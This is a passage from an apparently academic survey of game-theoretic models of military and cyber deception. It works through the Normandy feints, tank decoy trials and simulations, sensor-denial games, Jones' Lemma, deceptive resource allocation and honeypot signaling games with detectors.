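These habits come from short chains of reasoning. A liar expects to meet a believer, and an inverter expects to meet a liar. Some truth-tellers are honest, and others tell the truth because they expect an inverter. All the naive attackers go to Calais, where the prize is larger. The remaining players are sophisticated. They can't tell which type they are facing, but they know how common each type is and choose the best reply.

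Let b, i and s be the shares of believers, inverters and sophisticated players among the defenders. When believers outnumber inverters, a sophisticated attacker has two ways to exploit them. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais fools only the believers and earns a·b. Announcing Calais and landing in Normandy fools the believers and, under the conditions below, the sophisticated defenders too. It earns b + s, which equals 1 − i. The attacker feints at Calais and lands in Normandy when three conditions hold:

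1. Believers outnumber inverters, so b > i.
2. The smaller prize wins more often by enough to make up for its size, so a·b < 1 − i.
3. Sophisticated attackers are rare compared with truth-tellers. If S and T are their shares among the attackers, S < a·T.

The third condition explains why a sophisticated defender would act on an enemy's message. For example, suppose that 60 percent of attackers are liars, 20 percent are truth-tellers and 20 percent are sophisticated. Half of the "Calais" messages then come from truth-tellers, who attack Calais, and half from sophisticated attackers, who land in Normandy. After a "Calais" message, the defender's expected loss is 0.5 from defending Calais and 0.7 from defending Normandy. Only liars send a "Normandy" message, so Calais is again the right place to defend. The sophisticated defender therefore always stays at Calais, knowing that one attacker in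 five will land in Normandy and win, because the expected loss from those landings is smaller than the loss from leaving Calais open to everyone else.

Suppose also that the defenders are 45 percent believers, 15 percent inverters and 40 percent sophisticated. A feint at Calais is then worth 0.85 to the sophisticated attacker, and a feint at Normandy is worth 0.63.

Crawford considers the case in which believers are three times as common as inverters and liars three times as common as truth-tellers. When a is 1.4, the Fortitude pattern then requires believers to make up less than 58 percent of defenders and sophisticated players less than 26 percent of attackers. He calls these ranges plausible. If believers make up more than 58 percent of defenders, the attacker should instead feint at Normandy and attack Calais. If sophisticated players are common on both sides, everyone's expected payoff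 is the same as in the game without messages.

The simpler account, based on wrong probabilities, does not explain why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the larger prize. Crawford's answer is that the attacker has to give up part of the prize to win against skeptical defenders as well as gullible ones. But this answer depends on population shares that nobody measured in 1944, and values above and below 58 percent give opposite predictions. It is more convincing as an account of how feinting at Calais could be rational than as proof of why the Allies did it.

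Some laboratory evidence supports the naive types. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, discusses experiments by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender who knew a number from 1 to 5 sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The sender gained if the receiver's choice was too high. In one treatment their interests differed so much that, in equilibrium, the receiver should have ignored every message. Senders still told more of the truth, and receivers believed more of what they were told, than the theory predicts. The players had some interests in common, unlike the two sides in an invasion, so the result supports the Normandy model only indirectly.

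A story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* illustrates the opposite error, disbelieving a true message, which Crawford calls inverting it. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught.

### Feints that use real troops

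Inflatable tanks were cheap, but bombing Calais to mislead the Germans used bombs that the Allies could have dropped on Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee center their model on this tradeoff. An attacker divides one unit of force between two places. The defender sees a noisy signal of which place is getting more, then divides one unit of their own. The attacker's payoff is the attacking force minus the defending force at the one place that matters.

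The attacker sends a share z of its force to the wrong place, and the sign points there with probability p(z). With no feint, p(0) = 0, and with an even split, p(½) = ½. Hendricks and McAfee call the observation noisy if p(z) is greater than z for every feint smaller than half the force, and revealing if p(z) is less than z for every such feint. For example, a feint with a tenth of the force might mislead the defender 30 percent of the time under noisy observation and 2 percent of the time under revealing observation.

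When the defender's observations are noisy, the attacker always makes a small feint and sends most of the force to the real target. The feint sometimes succeeds, but the sign the defender sees points to the real target more often than not, so the defender puts more force where it points.

Under revealing observation, a small feint is nearly useless. A large one would work if the defender believed the sign, but a defender who knew that the attacker always made a large feint would defend the other place. The attacker therefore has to choose unpredictably between sending the whole force to the real target and sending more than half of it to the wrong one. Large feints succeed because honest attacks are common enough for the defender to keep believing the sign.

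This has an odd consequence for the value of good reconnaissance. Consider an attacker to whom only one place matters:

| How well the defender sees | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing, once the attacker makes even a tiny feint | close to ½ |
| In between, with p(z) = z | 0 |
| Almost always sees which force is larger | close to ¼ |

As the defender's view gets clearer, the attacker does worse at first and then better. When the defender can reliably see which force is larger, the attacker needs only slightly more than half its force to create a false sign. Hendricks and McAfee prove that the attacker prefers the more revealing of two revealing technologies. They also prove that, if the defender is risk-neutral, the attacker prefers the less revealing of two noisy ones. A cautious defender spreads their force more evenly, which helps the attacker if observation is noisy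 and makes no difference if it is revealing.

Hendricks and McAfee class Normandy as a case of noisy observation, in which a small diversion was enough and the Allies could attack with most of their forces. This fits the evidence on ground forces fairly well, since NDU Press (2021) reports that German estimates of the invading force ranged from 10 to 70 divisions. The bombing fits less well. Bombing is easy to observe, and the Allies dropped twice as many bombs on the false target as on the true one, which resembles the large feint of the revealing case. The army and the air force may have faced different observation problems.

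Crawford objected to an earlier version of the model on three grounds. He argued that faking an army takes far fewer resources than diverting one, that the choice between Calais and Normandy should not be left to chance, and that a one-off invasion is a poor setting for a delicate balance of random choices. Hendricks and McAfee reply to part of this by noting that the earlier version let the two places differ in value, and the attacker's behavior kept the same general form. But the attacker in that version still chooses the landing place at random, so the model explains why there was a feint but not why it was at Calais.

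The two models also make different assumptions about rationality. In Crawford's game, the message works because some players are naive. Hendricks and McAfee's model works without naive players, because a feint that uses real force cannot be dismissed as empty talk. Their result supports the argument in *Application and Value of Deception*, a book chapter on game theory, that deception can arise between strictly rational players.

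### The army that did not exist

All three accounts so far treat the Germans as unsure where the Allies would land. By the evening of June 6 they knew that the Allies had landed in Normandy, but they still kept the 15th Army at Calais. They had overestimated the number of armies in England. In hypergame terms, they overperceived, because the game they perceived included a landing force that the Allies did not have.

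The stability test used above for the fall of France came out of a line of work that includes *A procedure for analyzing hypergames* (Takahashi, Fraser and Hipel, 1984). The same test can show the phantom army's effect after the landing. The next table is illustrative and ranks the outcomes for each side in the game as the Germans saw it, with 1 as the best.

| Outcome in the German game | Germany | Allies |
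|---|---|---|
| 15th Army moves to Normandy, no landing at Calais | 1 | 4 |
| 15th Army stays, Allies land at Calais | 2 | 3 |
| 15th Army stays, no landing at Calais | 3 | 2 |
| 15th Army moves to Normandy, Allies land at Calais | 4 | 1 |

The third row is the historical outcome, and it is stable. Germany could move from its third choice to its first by sending the 15th Army to Normandy. But the Allies could then move from their fourth choice to their first by landing Patton's army at an undefended Calais, which would give Germany its worst outcome. Germany therefore keeps the 15th Army where it is. The Allies have no reason to move either, because landing against the waiting 15th Army would be worse for them than leaving it idle.

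The Allied game lacks the two rows with a landing at Calais, so nothing would deter Germany from moving the 15th Army, which makes the same outcome unstable. The inflatable tanks worked as a threat that the Allies never had to carry out.

This kind of reasoning fits 1944 better than 1940 because the Germans had time to move and feared a particular Allied response. The deception was also hard to disprove. It put the main invasion in the second half of July, so the Germans expected a quiet June at Calais. Postwar interrogations of General Alfred Jodl and others suggested that any Germans who suspected a trick thought the divisions in southeast England were real but had always been meant for Normandy.

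A Bayesian model could describe the same mistake as Germany assigning the phantom army a high probability. The hypergame also shows clearly how one nonexistent option gave Germany a reason to keep an outcome it should have left at once. It does not explain how Germany came to include the army in its game. Explaining that still requires the other accounts, along with the agents, the radio traffic and the dummy tanks.

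### An observer with no theory of the sender

A target recognizer does not model why an enemy is showing it something. The idea of deception as creating wrong probabilities applies best to such a machine, because it does not depend on the victim's reasons. If a program's estimate of the probability of an attack rises past a threshold, it can trigger the wrong response, whatever led to the estimate.

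Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, study an observer of this sort. A vehicle crosses a network of roads toward one of several goals. The observer estimates the probability of each goal G from the vehicle's position with the formula

P(G | s_T) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(s_T) − V_G(s_0)),

where s_0 is the starting point, s_T is the present position, and V_G is higher the more cheaply the vehicle can get from a position to G. Roughly speaking, a goal becomes more probable as the vehicle gets closer to it. The observer allows for some inefficient driving but not for deceit. A vehicle that heads for a false goal before turning away can therefore raise that goal's probability, much as the troops near Dover drew attention to Calais.

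The observer can also act on its estimate by closing roads or making them harder to travel. Suttle and colleagues plan routes that reveal as little as possible about which closure would do the most harm. They tested these routes in simulations on small grids that did not rely on human gullibility. When the observer acted while the goal was still uncertain, the routes were easier to travel than those planned for the worst case and than deceptive routes planned for an observer who only watches.

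Crawford's model of limited reasoning applies to machines in a simpler form. A program that takes every signal at face value is a believer, and it never becomes an inverter unless somebody reprograms it. A double bluff like Kongming's does not work on it because it cannot suspect a bluff. If the program makes all the decisions, b is 1 and i is 0. The second condition for Fortitude then requires a to be less than 1, but a is greater than 1, so the attacker should feint at Normandy and take Calais. In the model, feinting at Calais and landing at Normandy made sense in 1944 only because some of the defenders might have been skeptical. Against a machine, whether that choice makes sense depends on whether a skeptical person can overrule the program.

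The hypergame splits into two parts. In the first, a recognizer can count inflatable tanks as real ones and so report an army that does not exist. In the second, the staff officers who read the count, or another program that plans the defense, infer that this army will land at Calais if the 15th Army leaves.

Sensor noise affects machines as much as people, and *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, by Fuchs and Khargonekar, models a game in which one player watches through a network of sensors while the other tries to deceive it. The defender's ability to adjust, which Hendricks and McAfee assume, does not carry over to machines. Their attacker has to vary the feints because a human defender would learn to distrust a predictable one. Suppose instead that a program always sends the whole defense to the place where the sensor detects the larger force. If the sensor is almost perfect, the attacker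 can send slightly more than half the force to one place as a feint every time, and the rest arrives unopposed at the other. The attacker's payoff is then almost ½, twice what it could expect against a defender who adjusts. With a middling sensor, where p(z) = z, the attacker would gain nothing. Under this fixed rule, the better sensor leaves the defender worse off even though it measures the two forces correctly.

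## Dummy targets in military operations research

The inflatable tanks near Dover were meant to mislead the enemy about where an army would land. Dummy tanks near the front can also draw fire away from real ones, and this effect is easier to measure because testers can count the shots. In the late 1980s the US Army issued the Multispectral Close Combat Decoy, a life-size picture of an M1 tank on canvas with an aluminum frame. A power unit blew warm air into bags in the canvas, so the decoy looked like a tank through a thermal sight as well as to the naked eye.

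In his Army master's thesis, *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, Blanks (1994) reports that the Army fielded about 1,200 tank decoys and cites a price of about $3,500 each, compared with $3 million for a real tank. Blanks had commanded a tank company in Germany, where most of his fellow commanders left their decoys sealed in the supply room. In one night exercise, he set up seven decoys in front of an approach he could not defend well. The attackers fired and maneuvered against them, exposing their own flanks to a platoon of real tanks.

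### The trials at Fort Hunter Liggett

The Army tested the decoys more systematically in the spring of 1993 at Fort Hunter Liggett, California. BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's report to the Army, describes the trials and shows how to use their data in combat simulations.

The first part tested how convincing the decoys looked. Moving and stationary observers viewed a group of decoys from several distances, by day and by night, through the Army's standard visual and infrared sights. The testers collected 50 to 100 valid responses at each distance for each type of sight and lighting. BRTRC used these responses to calculate the probability that an observer detected an object and the probability that an observer correctly identified an object after detecting it.

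The second part was a mock battle in which a platoon of M1 tanks, sometimes with decoys, defended a position against a larger force of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. The exact detection, identification and engagement rates are in a classified annex. The public report says only that a "large fraction" of the engagements went to decoys and other false targets, whether or not the crews could tell them from real tanks.

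There were fewer data on firing than on detection. BRTRC excluded shots from the 30 mm cannon, which it did not consider a serious weapon against the defending tanks. That left between 2 and 60 samples per condition from the attacking tanks and between 0 and 32 from the infantry vehicles. BRTRC discarded the infantry vehicle data as statistically too weak. The tank data showed that a crew's identification of a target significantly affected whether the crew fired.

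The trials also covered only two of the five decoy effects that BRTRC lists: attackers may shoot at decoys, or hold fire because they mistake a real tank for a decoy. The trials did not cover the other three, in which attackers change their route, spread out for an assault too early, or take longer to choose targets. The data therefore gave no way to estimate how often attackers would change direction, which is what had helped Blanks in Germany.

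### From the trials to the simulations

The Army's combat simulations treated an engagement as a chain of events. A crew detects a target, identifies it, fires, hits and kills, and each step has a probability that depends on the steps before it. Most of these simulations contained only real targets, so the simulated crews wasted little time or ammunition. BRTRC added decoys and false targets and let crews identify any object as real, as a decoy or as unknown. For an object that is actually of type x, the probability of a kill becomes

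P(kill | x) = P(detect | x) × [Σᵢ P(identify as i | x) × P(fire | identified as i)] × P(hit | x) × P(kill | hit, x).

The sum in brackets covers the three identifications. The following numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.

| Crew identifies the object as | Probability if it is a decoy | Probability if it is a real tank | Probability that the crew then fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tank | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
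| Decoy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unknown | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For a decoy, the bracket is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.66. For a real tank, it is 0.74. If crews detect 80 percent of both, they fire at 53 percent of the decoys and 59 percent of the tanks. Decoys can therefore draw nearly as much fire as tanks even when crews identify only 60 percent of the decoys they detect as real, because crews also fire at some objects they are unsure about. The formula also works for recognition software. If the software has no class for decoys, the middle row is zero and its share moves to the other two rows.

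BRTRC measured the effect with the loss exchange ratio, the attacker's losses divided by the defender's. In its simulations, decoys improved this ratio by 20 to 50 percent, and simulations without the new formula understated the ratio by 15 to 25 percent. With the formula, the simulated ratio came within about 5 percent of the ratio in the mock battles. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probabilities came from the same trials. BRTRC also ran the test on its own simulation, with some features switched off to imitate the Army's.

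An older set of simulations gives a similar result. In 1988 an Army agency used Janus, one of the Army's standard simulations, to run a battle in which two companies with 28 tanks defended against a Soviet-style tank regiment. According to Blanks, adding 28 decoys cut the average number of tanks lost from 16.4 to 13.4 and raised the attacker's losses from 57.0 to 59.6 vehicles. The loss exchange ratio rose from about 3.5 to 4.4, a 28 percent increase. Each decoy in Janus kept working until the attacker hit it at least six times or came within 500 meters.

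Placement also mattered. In 1993 the Army ran a comparable battle on CASTFOREM, another of its simulations, with 20 decoys for 28 tanks. The defenders lost 8.1 tanks on average without decoys, 7.2 with decoys among the tanks and 6.7 with decoys off to one side. Blanks's statistical tests of such differences deserve little weight. The raw Janus data no longer existed, and he seems to have assumed the spread of the results rather than measured it, since nearly every standard deviation in his tables, for both simulations, is about 16 percent of the corresponding average.

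### When shooting stops paying

Enough decoys can make it irrational to shoot at all. Suppose that a share r of the contacts in a gunner's sight are real and that the gunner cannot tell which. Killing a real target is worth V. A shot costs c, which includes the ammunition, the time and the risk of revealing the gunner's position. If every shot destroys the object it hits and no shot misses, a shot at a random contact is worth rV − c on average. Shooting pays only if

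rV > c, or r > c/V.

This value of r is the engagement threshold. With D decoys for each real target, r is 1/(1 + D), so the expected gain from a shot falls to zero when D reaches V/c − 1. If V is 100 and c is 20, the threshold is r = 0.2, or four decoys for each real target. The expected gain per shot is 5 with three decoys, zero with four, and about −3 with five.

The threshold is very sensitive to the cost of a shot. If V is the $3 million price of a tank and a missile costs $30,000, shooting is worthwhile until r falls to 1 percent. Reaching that level would take 99 decoys per tank, which would cost about $350,000 at the price Blanks cites. But a crew with only two missiles left must consider what else it could hit with them, so c may be far above the purchase price. If a shot kills only half the time, the threshold in the first example doubles to 0.4, and 1.5 decoys per real target are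 enough.

Decoys help the defender whether or not shooting is worthwhile for the gunner. While it is still worthwhile, decoys absorb shots, and with three decoys for each real tank, only one shot in four is fired at a real tank. Once shooting is no longer worthwhile, a rational gunner leaves the real tanks alone too, but only if the gunner knows about the decoys.

BRTRC draws a similar distinction for simulations. If the simulated attackers do not know that the enemy has decoys, the decoys only absorb ammunition. If the attackers do know, the simulation also needs the probability that they mistake a real tank for a decoy. To exploit this mistake, Blanks suggests that the defender let the enemy discover that a position is fake, then move real tanks into it after dark.

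Recognition software has no engagement threshold unless someone programs one in, because its confidence score does not depend on r. A canvas tank that scores 0.9 alone in a valley still scores 0.9 as one of ten, so a program that fires at everything above a fixed score will keep firing after shooting is no longer worthwhile.

In a second set of Janus runs, the defenders lost an average of 23.0 tanks with one decoy per tank, 22.8 with one and a half, and 30.0 with four. These results seem to contradict the idea that more decoys protect tanks better. Blanks concludes that so many decoys alerted the enemy. However, the attackers detected the defending tanks less often with four decoys per tank than with one, though they fired at them more. BRTRC also rated Janus as unable to represent how decoys affect an attacker's maneuvers, although people can decide those maneuvers during a run.

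These runs don't test the threshold either, because nothing indicates that the simulated gunners weighed the value of a kill against the cost of a shot. They also don't show whether four decoys per tank were worse than none, because the second set had no runs without decoys and cannot have used the same force as the first. The first force had only 28 tanks, fewer than the average loss of 30 in the second set.

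### Controlling what the attacker sees

The threshold treats all contacts alike. In practice, a defender can choose which units to hide and which to leave in view, and an attacker who knows this has to decide whether to trust what is visible. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) studies this problem with two targets of equal value and three defense units. The defender divides the units between the targets, and the attacker strikes one target. The attacker's loss is 0 if no units defend that target, c₁ if one does, c₂ if two do and 1 if all three do.

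Suppose that c₁ is 0.4 and c₂ is 0.8. If the attacker sees nothing, its best strategy is to choose a target at random. The defender also chooses at random which target gets two units and which gets one, and the attacker's average loss is 0.6.

If the defender instead controls everything the attacker sees, it could reveal the single unit at the weaker target, hoping the attacker will choose the stronger one. But the attacker can ignore the display, as fully rational players ignore messages in Crawford's model of Normandy, and choose at random as before, so the average loss is still 0.6. Hespanha and colleagues call this paradoxical because the defender gains nothing from complete control over the attacker's information.

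Deception becomes useful when the defender has only partial control. Suppose the attacker's sensors detect a hidden unit with probability q and an exposed unit with a higher probability p, and report only whether they have detected at least one unit at a target. They will detect a hidden pair with probability 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q². If p is greater than this, the sensors are more likely to detect a single exposed unit than a hidden pair, so the defender can make the weaker target look like the stronger one.

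For example, if q is 0.3 and p is 0.8, the sensors find a hidden pair 51 percent of the time. If the defender exposes the single unit in 42 percent of games and hides it in the rest, the sensors find it with probability 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.3, which is also 51 percent. A sighting is equally likely at the strong target and the weak one, so the attacker cannot use it to tell them apart. The next table gives the attacker's average loss in this example.

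| What the defender does | What the attacker does | Attacker's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hides all units | Avoids the target with a sighting | 0.558 |
| Exposes the single unit in 42 percent of games | Chooses at random | 0.600 |
| Always exposes the single unit | Avoids the target with a sighting | 0.658 |

(When the sensors report units at both targets or at neither, the attacker in the first and third rows tosses a coin.)

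More generally, Hespanha and colleagues prove that the attacker's sensors are worthless if p > 2q − q² and c₁ + c₂ ≥ 1. The attacker's average loss is then (c₁ + c₂)/2, the same as without sensors. The first condition holds for two-thirds of the combinations in which p is at least q, though nobody knows how often real sensors meet it. If c₁ + c₂ is below 1, splitting the units is a poor defense, so this kind of deception hurts the defender more and the sensors keep some of their value. If p is at most 2q − q², the attacker generally does better by avoiding sightings than by ignoring them.

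The middle row of the table shows the most that deception can achieve against an attacker who understands the game. Deception can remove the benefit of the attacker's sensors, but it cannot leave the attacker worse off than one with no sensors. Only an attacker who trusts every sighting, such as a program with a fixed rule, suffers the larger loss in the last row.

### Jones' Lemma

Most armies can check what they see in more than one way. Jones' Lemma, a rule in the intelligence literature named after the British physicist and scientific intelligence pioneer R. V. Jones, holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information. But, within limits, the more of these channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

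Fuchs and Khargonekar modeled the rule as a game in 2011. The leader of a drug network hides drugs in a community center or a warehouse, and the police raid one of the two. The table gives the police's payoff for each combination of choices, and the leader tries to minimize that payoff.

| | Police raid the center | Police raid the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the center | 4 | 3 |
| Drugs in the warehouse | 1 | 5 |

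Without informants, both sides choose at random with suitable probabilities, and the police can expect a payoff of 3.4. If there are n informants who always know where the drugs are and the leader cannot bribe them, the police always find the drugs. The leader therefore uses the center, where a discovery does less damage, and the police get 4.

Suppose instead that the leader can bribe informants at a price of k each. The leader's best plan is to use the center 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, the drugs are in the warehouse and the leader bribes every informant to name the center. All the informants then name the center every time, so the police learn nothing from them. The bribes cost the leader 0.2 × n × k on average, and Fuchs and Khargonekar count this money as a gain for the police. The payoff to the police is therefore

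3.4 + 0.2nk.

Deception is worthwhile for the leader as long as this is less than 4, so nk must be less than 3. Fuchs and Khargonekar express the condition as a "Jones' ratio", here 3/(nk), and the leader gives up on deception when it falls below 1. When k is 0.2, corrupting 5 informants holds the police to 3.6, but with 15 the leader only breaks even. When k is 2, deceiving two informants is no longer worthwhile. When k is 0.01, the leader can corrupt 25 informants and hold the police to 3.45.

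The game reproduces the first half of Jones' Lemma well, since each extra channel requires another bribe, but it captures the second half less well. Corrupting all the informants leaves the police as ignorant as they were without informants, much like the attacker with worthless sensors, but it doesn't make them believe the false story, because they know the leader's strategy. They would believe it only if they underestimated how many informants the leader had bribed.

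The Army's canvas tank was designed to deceive both the eye and the thermal sight. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an exercise in Germany in which US soldiers added a third channel, radio. They hid their real guns and, elsewhere, placed inflatable ones next to emitters broadcasting a signal they knew the opposing force was looking for. An opponent who checked the picture against the radio signal would have found that the two matched. Adding a second sensor to a recognizer therefore helps only if faking both signals costs the enemy much more than faking one.

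### Decoys and the initiative

An army that can choose when to fight gains more from good information, because it can wait until the reports look favorable. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, models this with two players who each prepare one of two actions. One player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ. Before acting, each player gets a report on what the other is preparing, and the report may be wrong.

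If both players must agree to fight and both get correct reports two-thirds of the time, each wins half the battles. If one player gains the initiative, meaning the power to force a battle at any time, that player can attack whenever the report shows a winning position. They then win two-thirds of their battles, because their reports are correct two-thirds of the time.

The other player can respond with decoys. A decoy replaces the opponent's report with probability δ, and the deceiver decides how often it should be false. Let p be the accuracy of a genuine report and ξ the probability that a decoy points to the wrong action. The accuracy of the reports the opponent receives becomes

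δ(1 − ξ) + (1 − δ)p.

With p at two-thirds and δ at one-half, the deceiver lowers the opponent's chance of winning to exactly 50 percent by making two decoys in three false. Making them all false would lower it to 33 percent, but an opponent who knew this would do the opposite of what the reports indicated and win two-thirds of the battles again. Against such an opponent, some decoys therefore have to be accurate. An unsuspecting opponent does not reverse the reports, so the deceiver can make every decoy false. The following table, calculated from Kuhle's formulas, gives the opponent's chance of winning.

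| | Opponent has the initiative | Neither side has it |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 67% | 50% |
| Decoys that the opponent expects | 50% | 33% |
| Decoys against an unsuspecting opponent | 33% | 20% |

Kuhle concludes that decoys are most valuable against an opponent who has the initiative, especially an unsuspecting one. In this example, whether the opponent suspects decoys matters much more than who has the initiative. An opponent who doesn't expect decoys loses 33 percentage points if they have the initiative and 30 if neither side does. An opponent who expects them loses 17 in both cases.

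### Solving for deception

In these games the deceiver makes one choice before the other side acts. A longer operation gives the defender several chances to mislead the attacker, and each one affects how the attacker interprets the next. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, April 2026) studies this as the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game. An attacker moves across a map toward several possible targets, only one of which is real. At each step the defender, who knows which is real, adds resources to one target while the attacker watches. Resources at a decoy don't protect the real target, but they may send the attacker in the wrong direction.

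The main example uses a grid of 16 squares with two possible targets. The attacker initially assigns a 20 percent probability to Target 0 being the real one and 80 percent to Target 1. The defender earns 1 for each step spent reinforcing the real target before the attacker reaches either one, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one.

The defender can expect a result of −20.6 if the attacker knows which target is real, and −16.68 if the attacker doesn't know and both sides play optimally. Pan and colleagues attribute this 19 percent improvement to purposeful deception, which means misleading the attacker only when doing so improves the defender's result.

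When Target 0 is real, the defender begins by reinforcing it with probability 0.71 and the decoy with probability 0.29. When Target 1 is real, the defender reinforces Target 0 with probability 0.16. If the attacker sees resources go to Target 0, Bayes' rule therefore puts the probability that it is real at

(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53.

In one line of play, the defender then keeps reinforcing Target 0 whichever target is real, so the attacker's belief that Target 0 is real stays at 0.53. The attacker eventually reaches a square where the routes to the two targets divide. Going to Target 0 gives the defender −19 if that target is real and 1 if it is not, while going to Target 1 gives the defender −25 if that target is real and 4 if it is not. At a belief of 0.53, both routes give the defender an expected payoff of about −9.6, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either.

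Such a game is hard to solve because the attacker's belief depends on the defender's strategy, while the best strategy depends on what the attacker will believe. The equations multiply the probabilities of the defender's earlier choices by those of later ones, which makes them hard to solve directly. Pan and colleagues replace these products with joint probabilities. For example, the probability that Target 0 is real and the defender first reinforces the decoy is 0.2 × 0.29, or 0.058. The probability that Target 0 is real and the defender first reinforces it is 0.142, and the two must add up to 0.2, the initial probability that Target 0 is real. At each later step, the new joint probabilities must add up to the probability of the branch they continue.

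These conditions and the defender's guaranteed payoff are all linear, so the game becomes a linear program. Standard software can find the joint probabilities that maximize this payoff. Dividing 0.058 by 0.2 then gives the defender's strategy, which is to use the decoy 29 percent of the time. A second linear program, the dual of the first, gives the attacker's strategy.

As a check, Pan and colleagues changed one side's strategy at a time. The defender's payoff was −8.32 against an attacker who moved at random and −0.85 against one who always went to the less likely target, both much better than −16.68. A defender who always reinforced the real target still got −16.68 if the attacker did not adapt. But an attacker who noticed this would know the real target after the first move, and the defender's payoff would fall to −20.6.

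The method can handle more than two targets and any map, but only for short games. In the worst case, the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of moves, because the program needs separate variables for every possible history. The example used a very small map and allowed the attacker at most about ten moves, and Pan and colleagues leave larger maps to future work.

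## Honeypots and receivers that carry a detector

A honeypot is a decoy computer that a network's defenders set up to attract intruders. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so activity on it strongly suggests a break-in. It also takes up time that an intruder could have spent on real machines. Like the Army's canvas tanks, a honeypot has to look real, but an intruder can examine it more closely than a gunner can examine a tank. The intruder may notice, for example, that the mouse moves too regularly or that all the traffic comes from a single source.

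*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which Carroll and Grosu applied signaling games to honeypots. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) added a detector that sometimes warns the receiver of deception. This is the closest signaling model to machine target recognition because its receiver combines an object's appearance with an unreliable test of whether that appearance is false.

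### The game with a detector

The game has four steps:

1. Chance determines whether a system is a honeypot, with probability p, or a production system, meaning one that people really use. Both players know p.
2. The defender sees which it is and makes the system look active or inactive. Production systems are naturally active and honeypots naturally inactive, so the honest signals are "active" for a production system and "inactive" for a honeypot. To send the other signal, the defender can simulate users on a honeypot or reduce the visible traffic on a production system.
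3. The detector raises an alarm with probability β if the signal is deceptive and with probability α if it is honest. These are its true-positive and false-positive rates, and β is at least as high as α.
4. The attacker sees the signal, learns whether there was an alarm, and attacks or withdraws.

The attacker wants to attack production systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the reverse. Neither signal costs anything to send.

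The attacker updates the prior twice, once for the signal and once for the alarm. Let s(m | t) be the probability that the defender shows signal m for a system of type t, and let λ(e | t, m) be the probability of the evidence e, which is either an alarm or no alarm. The attacker's belief that the system is of type t is then

P(t | m, e) = λ(e | t, m) · s(m | t) · P(t) / Σₖ λ(e | k, m) · s(m | k) · P(k),

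where the sum covers both types. If α equals β, the alarm carries no information and this is an ordinary signaling game. If β is 1 and α is 0, the detector exposes every lie.

The game has no fully separating equilibrium because the defender, like the owner of the dummy guns, would gain by faking the signal.

### Five ranges of the prior

The outcome depends on p, the share of systems that are honeypots. In Pawlick and colleagues' main example, β is 90 percent and α is 30 percent. The attacker gains 15 by attacking a production system rather than withdrawing, and 22 by withdrawing from a honeypot rather than attacking it. With no useful signal or detector, the attacker would attack when 15(1 − p) > 22p, or when p is below about 41 percent. The detector divides the possible values of p into five ranges.

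| Share of honeypots | Defender's signals | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All systems active, or all inactive | Always attacks |
| 9% to 19% | All active | Always attacks |
| 19% to 67% | Honest and deceptive signals mixed | Uses both the signal and the alarm |
| 67% to 83% | All inactive | Always withdraws |
| Above 83% | All active, or all inactive | Always withdraws |

The 19 percent limit shows how these boundaries arise. If every system looks active, the detector flags 90 percent of the honeypots and 30 percent of the production systems. Attacking a flagged system pays if

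0.3 × 15 × (1 − p) > 0.9 × 22 × p,

which is true when p is below 18.5 percent. Honeypots are then so rare that more than half the alarms are false, and the attacker does better to ignore them.

Between 19 and 67 percent, the attacker heeds the alarms, so the defender can no longer make every system look active. If every system looked active, only the 10 percent of honeypots that set off no alarm would be attacked. Suppose the attacker also heeds alarms on inactive systems, attacking only when an alarm suggests a production system in disguise. An honest, inactive honeypot would then be attacked more often than a deceptive one, because it sets off a false alarm 30 percent of the time. The defender would therefore leave some honeypots inactive.

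In equilibrium, both sides choose partly at random. When 28 percent of systems are honeypots, the defender leaves 47 percent of them inactive and makes 9 percent of the production systems look inactive. The attacker trusts the signal if there is no alarm. After an alarm, the attacker does the opposite of what the signal suggests five times out of six.

Given these choices, neither signal is better for the defender. A honeypot draws an attack 25 percent of the time whether it is active (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6) or inactive (0.3 × 5/6). By the same arithmetic, a production system draws an attack 75 percent of the time whichever signal it shows, so the attacker makes the right choice three times out of four.

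Pawlick and colleagues prove that the attacker's equilibrium strategy earns the same payoff whatever the defender does. A program could therefore follow this strategy with a random number generator, without learning anything about the defender, but it would need the detector's correct error rates. If the defender improved the honeypots until the detector caught only 50 percent of the active ones, a program that kept the same strategy would attack 58 percent of them instead of 25 percent.

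### What a better detector changes

Better detectors widen the middle range and so eliminate some equilibria in which all systems look alike. For instance, a detector with rates of 95 and 10 percent extends the range from 19–67 percent to about 7–87 percent.

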